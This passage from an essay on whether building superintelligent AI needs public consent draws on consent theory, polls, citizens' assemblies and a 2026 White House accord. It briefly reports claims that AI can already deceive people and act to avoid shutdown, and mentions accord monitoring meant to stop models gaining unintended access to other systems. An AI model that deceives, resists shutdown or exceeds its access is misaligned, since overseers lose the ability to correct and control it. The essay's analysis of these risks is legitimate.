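A procedure must also give people power over the outcome. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue for a "Right to AI", a right of affected people to help govern AI systems as well as use them. They borrow the planner Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of participation, which has eight rungs, from manipulation to citizen control. Informing and consulting people are in the middle, where officials listen to people's views but can ignore them. Mushkani and colleagues cite evidence that AI developers rarely give the public more power than this, and they warn that participation without influence can become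 mere show. By that standard, surveying users before a release does not give a company their permission.

### The precedent of climate engineering

Climate engineering means deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming, for example by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Häggström considers it perhaps the closest analogy in the literature to deploying AI that exceeds human ability. Its effects would reach almost everyone and last for generations, and nobody could opt out. Under the Oxford Principles, a proposed set of rules for the field, researchers should therefore notify and consult the people their work affects, and "ideally" obtain their prior informed consent.

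Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* separates two purposes that consent might serve: making a decision legitimate, so that a government may act on it, and justifying a risk to the people who bear it. Wong concentrates on legitimacy, but the distinction matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a fair vote approves spraying aerosols to cool the climate, and the rains then fail in one region. The vote may show that the government was entitled to go ahead, but the farmers there can still ask why they should bear the loss. Collective authorisation is better suited to establishing legitimacy. Justifying the loss to the farmers requires something more, such as compensation or a share in the benefits.

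Wong then examines three models of consent. Explicit consent, in which each person actually agrees, cannot be obtained because the group includes people not yet born. Hypothetical consent requires a starting point that all reasonable people could accept, and Wong doubts that one exists for a technology that might change what people regard as a good life.

Implied consent, in his sense, is permission inferred from choices people have made in similar situations. If people accept the risks of flying, for instance, they supposedly also accept any new technology that is no more dangerous. This assumes that somebody can measure both risks on one scale and that people's values stay the same across settings. Neither assumption is safe when the probabilities are unknown. The model also favours experts, who can announce what the public has agreed to without asking.

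Wong's main conclusion is that the choice between these models depends on a prior view of politics. He cites the anthropologist Steve Rayner, who associated explicit consent with direct democracy, implied consent with markets and hypothetical consent with hierarchies. People who call sulphate spraying undemocratic because nobody can decide on it directly are therefore assuming participatory democracy. Someone who prefers representative government may think it enough for elected officials to decide. Wong does not choose a model, and he suggests that the right one may vary with the project and the political beliefs of the people affected.

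That leaves a developer free to pick whichever model suits him. David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer, whom Wong discusses, offer a more definite standard. They hold that decisions on climate engineering are legitimate if the political institutions that make them are legitimate, represent everyone affected and respect people's moral rights. This standard doesn't require people to vote on each experiment, but it is hard to meet for AI, because no existing institution with power over the leading companies represents everyone those companies affect.

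It is also harder to decide when to seek collective authorisation for AI. Critics of climate engineering fear that research will gather momentum until deployment becomes hard to stop, so they want the public involved from the research stage. Full-scale spraying of the atmosphere would still have a recognisable start. AI companies, by contrast, sell one model while they train the next, and the step that creates a serious danger may look much like the one before it.

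### Technology as a social experiment

van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, treats the introduction of any unfamiliar technology as an experiment on society. His starting point is a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change its course but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it may be too deeply embedded to change.

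The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who wants a vote on AI, because people would lack information if they voted early and the power to reverse course if they voted late. A series of votes, each approving only the next limited step, might help, but only if the steps are small enough for people to survive a mistake and learn from it.

The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed that a representative group should give informed consent on behalf of people with similar interests. Van de Poel objects that they never made clear whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, a single member could block the project, and if a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is still informed consent. He also points out that the information a reasonable person would want may not exist yet.

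He instead adapts the rules for medical experiments into sixteen conditions. Under several of them, experimenters should exhaust safer ways of learning about the risks, expand gradually, monitor the results, avoid making society dependent on the technology, and remain willing to stop. Others concern the people exposed, who must have information about the experiment, though approval by "democratically legitimized bodies" replaces their individual consent.

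van de Poel recognises that a majority might use such approval to sacrifice a few people for the benefit of the rest. His remaining conditions guard against this. The people exposed must be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it. Vulnerable people must be left out, receive extra protection or gain particularly from it. The experimenters must share out hazards and benefits fairly, and they must reverse any harm or, where that is impossible, compensate for it.

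*Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the framework to AI at work, where employers can realistically meet its conditions. An employer can, for example, try a scheduling system in one department, ask the staff about it and switch it off. But for a superintelligence that might kill everyone, a favourable vote would satisfy the condition of democratic approval, while nobody could meet the conditions of withdrawal, reversal and compensation.

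*The Need for Governance by Experimentation* makes a related point about biofuels. Calling something an experiment suggests that people can cancel it, or at least adjust it or withdraw, if the results are unacceptable. By that definition, launching an AI system that its makers could not switch off would not be an experiment.

The framework is weak when the danger is extreme, because it relies on learning by trial and error, which cannot protect people from an error that kills them all. Van de Poel's wariness of dramatic scenarios is fair, but it does not solve this problem. He cites the fear that tiny self-copying robots would consume the planet, which drew attention away from more likely problems with nanotechnology.

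### Which people would have to agree

Häggström's demand for a solid worldwide majority raises the question of how people would give their approval. In his earlier paper on risking everything, he argues that democratic consent would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understand that risk. He finds that neither exists. He also thinks the companies owe the public a vote even if no catastrophe follows, because success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society.

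An ordinary election is a poor way to ask the public whether it authorises the development of AI. Voters choose a candidate for her position on taxes, schools and immigration as well as AI, so her victory is weak evidence that they support her position on any one of them. A referendum would separate AI from the other issues, but someone would have to decide what question to put to voters.

The best-known proposal to make the development of a technology conditional on public approval is the Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, organised it in October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably".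 Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the number of signatories at over 50,000 soon afterwards. They included five Nobel laureates and prominent figures from the American left and right.

Under the statement, the ban could be lifted only if scientists thought superintelligence controllable and the public also approved. This partly solves the problem of information, because voters would not have to judge the technical question themselves. But the statement does not define "strong public buy-in", which could mean a two-thirds vote in every country or a few favourable opinion polls in one.

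#### Foreigners

The principle that everyone affected should have a say is hard to apply to most policies, because almost any decision affects somebody abroad. A danger of extinction affects everyone, so the principle clearly gives everyone a say, but there is no way to hold a worldwide vote. Governments could negotiate a treaty on their citizens' behalf, as they have for nuclear weapons, but some of those governments have never faced a free election.

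A worldwide vote could also hide deep regional disagreement. About a fifth of the world's people live in Africa. If all of them refused and three-quarters of everyone else agreed, there would still be a worldwide majority of 60 per cent. If the benefits went mainly to richer countries, the people outvoted would be those with least to gain. Requiring a majority in each region as well would prevent this, though it would give each region a veto.

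#### Children and people not yet born

About three in ten people are under 18. If only adults voted, 60 per cent of them would make up 42 per cent of the world's population, and Häggström's "majority of the world's population" would require the support of about 71 per cent of adults. Parents might vote on their children's behalf, but they might want a cure for themselves and so prefer an earlier launch than would suit a child.

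Later generations cannot vote under any scheme. A parliament could appoint trustees to represent them, but someone would still have to decide whether people who may never exist can have a claim to exist. On a person-affecting view they have no such claim, so the trustees would have little to represent, while on the opposite view the absence of these people is the largest defect of any vote held today.

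#### The minority

If two-thirds of the world's people approved the launch, about 2.7 billion would face a risk they had not approved. Democracies sometimes put unwilling people's lives at risk, most obviously when they conscript soldiers. But many constitutions protect basic rights from ordinary majorities, and the right to life is among the most basic.

The gamble with AI is fairer than conscription in one respect, because the majority risks its own lives along with everyone else's, whereas generals can send conscripts to fight while staying behind the lines themselves. But people who share the risk equally may not benefit equally. Someone who would get no treatments still risks her remaining years for nothing, and her complaint does not disappear because the people who expect a cure outnumber her.

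A vote is a more persuasive substitute for individual consent when the people on the losing side would share in the gains and when a smaller gamble would not be enough. It is least persuasive when the majority keeps the benefits, because then the vote shows only who had the power to decide.

### Whether development already has authorisation

A defender of AI companies can reply that the public has already given its permission. Hundreds of millions of people use AI products by choice, and investors and customers pay for more. Elected governments know what the companies are doing and could stop them. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes the American vice president praising his administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, and he was speaking for a government that Americans had elected.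 Representative democracy normally works this way. Nobody held a referendum on electricity or the internet, and in a free society people may generally do what the law does not forbid.

The defender can add that a rule of asking first favours the status quo, which nobody voted for either, and that a patient who would die without a new treatment is harmed by the delay. The rule also tends to protect established companies, which can afford lawyers and long approval procedures that new competitors cannot. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them a "moat" against competitors.

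These are good reasons not to demand a vote on every new product, but they are weaker for superintelligence. Buying a service authorises the seller to provide that service, at most. A student who asks a chatbot to check her essay has not consented to a far more powerful successor, and people who don't use the chatbot have not authorised even the current version. Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose owner signs forms that protect the manufacturer, although nobody asks the pedestrians whom the car might hit.

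Green concedes that sending a consent form to everyone in the United States would be hopelessly impractical, and he looks to elected officials to act for the public. That is reasonable, but it requires the officials to consider whether anyone may build superintelligence. A government that has not decided this has left the matter to the companies. Even a fairly elected American government has no mandate from the 96 per cent of humanity who live outside the United States.

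Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI's risk of causing human extinction. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious and irreversible harm. If they are right, an election victory could not authorise inaction, just as it could not authorise a government to ignore a known killer. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the precautionary principle's exact content, so few governments are likely to feel bound by it.

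The objection about the status quo also applies to the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition that would not be lifted without public approval. But 50,000 signatures cannot authorise a worldwide ban any more than they could authorise a launch. A legislature would have to impose the ban, and it would owe reasons to those who lose by it. A ban has the advantage over a launch that voters can repeal it if they change their minds, although some patients will have died by then.

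### What opinion surveys show

The most detailed poll on superintelligence accompanied the statement. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm weighted the sample to match the national population and gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

Respondents first read descriptions of two kinds of system. "Expert-level AI" could match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks and pursue complex goals independently. "Superhuman AI" would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Respondents then said how, if at all, developers should proceed.

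| Respondent's position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is confirmed safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The 34 per cent comes from subtraction, because the published figure for superhuman AI combines the top two rows into 64 per cent. The difference between those rows matters for the statement because people in the second might approve once scientists were satisfied, while people in the first would presumably still refuse. If everyone in the second row came to support superhuman AI after it was proven safe, at least half of American adults could support it, and perhaps two-thirds if the ambiguous group did too. On this evidence, the condition of strong public buy-in could be met in the United States.

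The institute's own account of the poll is less careful. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5 per cent support the "status quo" of fast, unregulated development, which is the share who chose "as quickly as possible". About another 11 per cent would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, which also describes the present arrangement fairly well. Hardin's press release for the institute, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), quotes its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His figure appears to count everyone who did not choose the fastest option, including undecided people.

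Most of the same respondents also saw good reasons to develop AI. Eighty-three per cent thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 75 per cent said the same of bringing education and healthcare to people regardless of location or income. For superhuman AI, 67 per cent thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason, and 58 per cent said the same of "ending disease, aging, and death". Bostrom's hope of much longer lives therefore appeals to a majority of Americans. But 66 per cent also thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The poll had no question about what risk of death people would accept for a longer life, so it cannot directly test Bostrom's figures.

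People can use AI, or expect it to advance, without approving of where it is heading. Forty-six per cent of the respondents used AI tools at least weekly, almost three times the share who wanted superhuman AI to go ahead through business processes or faster. Two-thirds believed that someone would develop superhuman AI, which suggests that many expected this to happen against their wishes.

Better-informed people seemed more cautious. Of those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72 per cent were in the top two rows for superhuman AI, compared with 49 per cent of the lowest scorers. However, respondents were marked correct for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who believe this are naturally more worried, so the scores partly measure worry. Respondents who described their knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to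 unrestricted development, with 46 per cent in favour.

Some answers also conflict. Among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both. The wording may have influenced other answers. In the description of superhuman AI, respondents read that many researchers expect it to follow expert-level AI rapidly, potentially within months or weeks, and that proponents argue for enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

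Other American polls from 2025, which the Future of Life Institute summarises, found more evenly divided opinion about AI in general. Quinnipiac University found that 44 per cent expected it to do more harm than good and 38 per cent more good than harm. YouGov found that 40 per cent expected a negative effect on society and 29 per cent a positive one. In a Pew Research survey, 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

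All these polls surveyed Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of the world's population. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, says in the press release that nobody building these systems had asked humanity whether it approved, but "We did – and they think it's unacceptable", although the poll surveyed 2,000 people in one country.

Even a perfect worldwide poll would not amount to consent. Respondents give an opinion without being told that their answer will permit anything. They may have thought about the question for half a minute, with no chance to hear objections or ask for a third option. The other 8 billion people have not agreed to let the sample decide for them, and a respondent who changes her mind next week cannot withdraw her answer. But a poll can still count against a claim of consent, because a company that says the public would agree if asked has to explain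 why most of those who were asked did not.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly also uses a small sample, but its members have time to learn. Organisers choose them to reflect the population, and the members hear evidence, question one another and make recommendations. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, review research on such forums. Participants learn a lot about the policy, often adopt more moderate views and come to recognise concerns they had not considered. People are also more willing to accept a decision that goes against them if they believe the process was fair, and collective authorisation depends on that willingness.

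For AI, an assembly could separate questions that a short poll combines. Members could consider whether they want the medical benefits at all, what evidence of safety would satisfy them, how long they would wait for it, and who should receive the treatments. They could also return a badly framed question to the organisers.

The main difficulty with assemblies is their size. According to Enríquez and colleagues, they typically have between 50 and 200 members. In a world assembly of 200, each member would represent about 40 million people. The members would understand the question far better than the public, but the public would not have gone through the same process and might see no reason to trust the result. An assembly is therefore best used to inform a wider vote or a decision by parliament.

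Enríquez and colleagues propose using AI to bring deliberation to many more people. Language models could summarise thousands of contributions, translate between participants and point out areas of agreement, while people would make all the judgements. Enríquez and colleagues warn that these models tend to flatter users, lean towards Western values and lose minority views in their summaries. Those faults might be tolerable on most subjects, but if the subject is whether to build more powerful AI, the companies seeking permission might also supply the software that summarises the public's answer. An independent body would need to control that software.

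An assembly also needs authority. If a government is free to set aside the recommendations of an assembly's members, their participation counts only as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, however well they deliberated.

### Who decided in 2026

Some of the year's calls for restraint came from inside the industry, including "Pacing the Frontier", a letter signed by employees of AI companies, and "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. People who build these systems know things the public does not, so their warnings can help voters decide. But voters did not elect them. A chief executive can restrain his own company, but he keeps the power to revoke that restraint. If he may not authorise the risk on everyone's behalf, he also may not decide for everyone what pace would make it acceptable.

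On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments with four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, partly to stop them gaining unintended access to other computer systems. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor is to check it independently, and a board committee is to review the reports and enforce repairs.

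The accord has some value as a safety measure, since an honest auditor may find a danger the company missed. But it is weak as an act of authorisation. Baker Botts notes that it contains no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agreed on how to supervise development, which assumes that development will continue, and nobody offered the public the option of stopping it. Only Americans had some indirect representation, through their president. They can vote for a new president, but that president could not enforce a voluntary promise.

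On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The Statement on Superintelligence uses nearly the same term for systems that outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while the government now uses it for an ordinary chatbot. This makes informed authorisation a little harder, because a voter who hears that her government supports "super intelligence" cannot tell which of the two it means.

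Early in October the president also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring, it is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, and to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the beginning of February 2027. This involves a wider range of people than the accord did, but they are only consulted and have no vote on what the report recommends.

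The government still has some power to intervene under existing law. The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and according to Baker Botts it is expected to compel executives to testify and produce documents. That could give the public information the companies would not have volunteered. But a consumer law investigation will not settle whether the companies should be allowed to endanger everyone's lives.

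Legislation comes closer to collective authorisation, because elected representatives debate it in public, it binds companies that object, and a later parliament can amend it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets duties according to the level of risk, bans some uses, and requires that people be able to shut certain systems down safely. But Druzin and colleagues point out that the Act does not directly address the danger of extinction, and the same is true of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. European legislators have therefore authorised and restricted particular uses of AI without deciding whether anyone may build superintelligence. People outside Europe also had no vote on these rules.

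A California bill shows how hard it can be to say what an elected government has authorised. The state's legislature passed the bill in 2024 to reduce catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Because Californians had elected both, a company could cite the veto as permission to continue, while a critic could cite the legislature's vote as a refusal. Federal policy also changed when Trump, after taking office, revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI standards. Voters can reverse a policy more easily than they can undo what companies built while it was in force.

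CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the six companies on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then too. Outsiders can use these dates to check whether the companies keep their promises, if the companies publish enough information. The commitments CNA lists include no public vote, no role for other countries and no level of risk at which the companies would have to stop.

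## How writing on AI risk has treated consent and fairness

Most writing on AI risk has been about how great the danger is and how to reduce it. Over two decades, writers in the field have come to say more about who should share in the gains, but they still say much less about who is entitled to take the risk. Nick Bostrom's work illustrates most of this change.

### "Astronomical Waste"

In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom estimated that if humanity settled other parts of the universe, our descendants could run about 10³⁸ simulated people per century in our supercluster of galaxies alone, as Cremer and Kemp (2024) recount in *Democratising Risk*. He concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Every year of delay means that some of those people never live, but a delay loses only a small part of the time available, while extinction loses all of it. If the settled universe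 would last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million years of settlement.

The argument is addressed mainly to total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being, regardless of who enjoys it. Consent and distribution play no part in that calculation. Most of the loss falls on people who would never exist and so can neither consent nor object. The 8 billion people now alive are about one part in 10²⁸ when compared with 10³⁸ lives a century, so in this calculation they matter mostly for the future they make possible.

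The paper's advice to put safety first also suits the people now at risk, but only because their interests happen to match those of future people. If risking everyone's life would remove a greater danger to humanity, the same reasoning supports taking that risk, whether or not anyone alive agrees.

Two later books brought the subject to a wide readership. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He puts the chance of such a catastrophe from AI at about one in ten over the next century. Ord gives several reasons for concern besides the number of future people, including duties to past generations. He also proposes that humanity, once safe, spend a long period reflecting on what future it wants. That would give people a say in humanity's goals, but it is different from getting their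 permission before running the risk.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell treats a related question as a design problem. He proposes machines that try to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. Because people want conflicting things, he also considers how a machine should weigh one person's wishes against another's. Engineers could solve that problem and build a machine that treats people fairly without asking anyone whether to take the risk of building it.

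### A share for everyone at risk

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn say more about the people at risk in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018; first version 2016). They ask how the special circumstances of superintelligence should change the views people already hold, whatever those are, rather than defend a theory of justice. For example, someone who now gives little weight to economic equality might have reason to give it more if AI made the world vastly richer. They arrive at twelve "desiderata", or desirable features of policy, three of which concern how to divide wealth and power.

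#### Universal benefit

Bostrom and his co-authors imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would bear her share of the risk from superintelligence without having taken part in the project or consented to it. They argue that fairness therefore entitles her to a "commensurate" portion of the benefits if things go well. Anyone who gives weight to fairness should want everyone alive at the time to share in the gains.

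They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, which says that policymakers should consider arranging payment for the risk itself, especially when compensation after the harm would be impossible because the victim would be dead or the person responsible couldn't pay. This partly answers Nozick's problem that some injuries are beyond compensation. In a footnote they warn that charging innovators for the dangers they create, without rewarding them for the good they do to others, could discourage useful experiments.

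The argument supports a share in proportion to the risk, but the policy desideratum they draw from it requires only that everybody get "some share". A free chatbot might meet that requirement and still fall far short of a proportionate share.

#### Epsilon-magnanimity

"Epsilon-magnanimity" means generosity that costs the giver almost nothing, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5 per cent of world output could give everyone $40,000 a year if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, which is about six doublings. This would take some 210 years at the pace of the past century, when output per person doubled roughly every 35 years, but Bostrom and colleagues expect advanced AI to make growth much faster.

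If one state became so rich that 0.1 per cent of its output could give everybody on Earth an excellent life, it would be crucial that it gave at least that much, and far less important whether it gave 1 or 10 per cent. A ruler unsure which moral claims are true would still have good reason to honour many of them, since each would cost so little.

This argument has the advantage of requiring very little agreement about justice. But a small gift to everyone may still be too little to compensate for the risk. Suppose the girl faces a 10 per cent chance of death, and a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the figure used earlier for Nozick's penny. Her expected loss is $1 million. She can collect only if she survives, so a payment that matched the risk would be about $1.1 million. At $40,000 a year, she would need about 28 years to receive that much. Most people would probably want more, because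 the amount someone would accept for a tiny risk of death does not simply scale up to a large one.

#### Continuity

Continuity means avoiding needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power. Bostrom and colleagues describe several ways superintelligence could concentrate both. If machines replace workers, more income goes to the owners of capital, who are fewer than the workers. The first developer might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Automated policing might let a government rule without the support of the public or even other elites.

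Preventing such outcomes protects most people, but continuity also preserves the present distribution of wealth, and a landless labourer has less to preserve than a landlord. Bostrom and his co-authors note that people who want to help the poor usually want less inequality, and would not be satisfied if a few poor people swapped places with rich people.

Some writers on AI risk also argue for agreeing early on how to share the gains. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, and most people value a second million dollars less than the first. Almost everyone would therefore benefit from a scheme that works like insurance, in which whoever wins shares with the rest. The same is true of power, since most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives. The argument weakens over time, because a company that becomes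 confident of winning has little reason to insure against losing.

#### The place of consent

Bostrom and colleagues call voluntary consent "a hugely important principle", but they discuss it as something superintelligence might undermine. They imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. Agreement would then prove little. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser or if an "AI guardian" approved the transaction. The same problem would complicate any later vote on AI, which is a reason to ask people before such systems exist.

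None of the twelve desiderata requires anyone's permission to build superintelligence. The girl would be owed a share of the gains, but the developers would not have to ask her, her parents or her government. The three desiderata about process are wisdom and technical understanding, speed and decisiveness, and the ability to adapt old norms. To meet the second, governments might need to "decide and impose" worldwide rules much faster than they now negotiate treaties, which would leave little time to consult the public. Bostrom and his co-authors mention in parentheses the alternative of slowing development enough for slower decision-making to keep up, which a government that took consent seriously would presumably prefer.

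They do not claim their list is complete, and a reader can add consent to it, but Bostrom has not added it since. In his 2026 paper on timing, he considers only people now alive, but he again leaves out the question of who may decide.

### Whose values define the danger

A developer who promises to share the benefits of superintelligence assumes that people want them. Cremer and Kemp, who write as members of the field they criticise, doubt that most people want the future that its best-known authors describe. They trace the field's dominant approach, which they call "techno-utopian", to total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists see value in using technology to turn humans into longer-lived, more capable beings, and strong longtermists think that effects on the very long-run future should decide some of our choices.

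These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. Bostrom's definitions of existential risk include any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically possible. Cremer and Kemp point out that, under these definitions, a billion years of equitable and sustainable life without major technical progress would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a nuclear war that killed everyone. Many people would find it absurd to put the two in the same category.

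Defining permanent stagnation as a catastrophe can turn an argument for caution about AI into an argument for building superintelligence despite the risk. A permanent ban on superintelligence would also count as a catastrophe, so a developer could claim to protect humanity by building it. The developer would then be risking some people's lives for a technological maturity they never wanted.

Cremer and Kemp object to relying on a moral theory that few people hold. They do not say such a theory must be false, but they argue that relying on it is dangerous because philosophers disagree about which theory is right, and undemocratic when the decisions affect everyone. They also reject the defence that scholars only explore ideas, noting that a report by the UN Secretary-General refers to existential risk, Boris Johnson cited Ord as British prime minister, and billionaires fund much of the research.

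Cremer and Kemp's evidence about what people believe is thin. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, but that doesn't show how common the view is among the public. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent were men and the median age was in the early thirties, but these figures don't show how many people outside the association share its views. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked. The American poll described earlier suggests that one of those ideas is popular, since a majority saw an end to ageing and death as a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Still, probably few people hold all three beliefs.

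Some writers on catastrophic risk want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of why extinction would be bad. They also want wider public deliberation about which risks are worth taking. The first proposal is easier to carry out for an asteroid than for AI. Researchers don't need a theory of the good to estimate the chance that an AI system escapes control, but they can't say whether a ban would be worthwhile without comparing the lives at risk with the cures people would forgo.

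In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, as on the person-affecting view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it causes. Further-loss views also count the loss of everything that would have come later, such as future generations, science and art.

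Consent matters much more on the equivalence view than on the further-loss view. If everyone freely chose not to have children, humanity would disappear within about 120 years. An equivalence theorist would see nothing wrong with this, while a further-loss theorist might regard it as a colossal tragedy. Torres also considers an AI that uses sound philosophical arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and thinks equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection. The possibility of a super-persuader is a reason to doubt this conclusion, because people might be unable to tell sound arguments from irresistible ones.

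Torres also points out that people who agree about preventing "human extinction" may mean different things. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include an AI. Under that definition, humanity would not go extinct if an AI killed every human being and survived. Someone who voted to accept "a 1 per cent risk of human extinction" in this sense might be accepting a far larger risk of being killed. She could give informed consent only if the ballot specified whose deaths the risk covered.

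### Whether fear of extinction crowds out fairness

*AI and the falling sky* (2024), an article in the Journal of Medical Ethics, argues that dramatic talk of extinction diverts attention from immediate problems. These include how to distribute AI's risks and benefits fairly and how to make the transition to a society with more AI just, especially for groups that have long been disadvantaged. The article also identifies a conflict of interest when leaders of technology companies lead the ethical debate, since the people warning of a future catastrophe may be selling products that already cause harm. It still concludes that society should take existential risk seriously alongside these other concerns.

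In *Silicon Sovereigns*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2025) finds a similar gap in writing on AI governance. He observes that most of it considers how to get the benefits of AI while limiting the risks, and that who will win and who will lose is "less commonly articulated". Optimists say that everyone will win and some pessimists say that everyone will lose, so distribution seems to need no discussion on either forecast. Chesterman adds that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about "missed uses", or being left behind.

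Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found some evidence of the gap when they examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, which they found by searching two academic databases in September 2024. Few of the papers covered the power of large technology companies, the infrastructure AI depends on or the politics around it. They also report the critics' claim that worry about uncontrollable AI uses up money, regulators' time and intellectual effort that would do more good elsewhere, but they do not test it. Papers chosen because they are about extinction will naturally cover other topics less, and their contents cannot show what the researchers would otherwise have studied.

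Defenders of work on extinction risk have several replies, the simplest being that extinction would kill the worst-off people along with everyone else. The girl in Azerbaijan therefore has as much reason as anyone to want it prevented. This answers the objection that extinction risk is a preoccupation of the rich. But preventing extinction may not be what would help her most, since she may face a much greater danger from disease or poverty. It also doesn't settle who should pay for prevention.

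Another reply is that preventing extinction does not require the techno-utopian values that Cremer and Kemp criticise. Torres, for example, rejects longtermism and is sceptical of forecasts that AI will kill everyone, but still sees the suffering and deaths that extinction would involve as strong reasons to avoid it. Häggström's 2025 paper likewise bases its case on people now alive. The contested values still matter in deciding how long to wait for more safety, since people who count future generations will usually accept a longer delay.

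The last reply is that attention is not a fixed sum, so worry about one danger need not reduce worry about another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, reported in their 2025 paper "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms". Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Every group was more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

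That is fairly strong evidence against the complaint as it applies to public opinion, but weaker evidence about institutions. A reader can easily worry about two things, but a legislature may have time for only one AI bill in a session, and a foundation can't give the same grant money to two research groups. To test for crowding-out among institutions, researchers would have to follow budgets and legislation over time and estimate what would have happened without the warnings about extinction. Some measures also serve both concerns. For example, an independent auditor with access to a company's models could look for discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities.

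After consultation, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope of the second International AI Safety Report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The stated reason for the change was that the 2026 edition is meant to complement other assessments, including one by a new United Nations scientific panel, that cover broader concerns such as fairness and human rights. The report also keeps chapters on jobs and on human autonomy. Supporters of the crowding-out thesis could cite the narrower scope, but whether fairness loses attention overall depends on how much governments listen to the other assessments.

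### Who assesses the risks

The people who assess AI risks are not representative of the people who would suffer from them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said and why.

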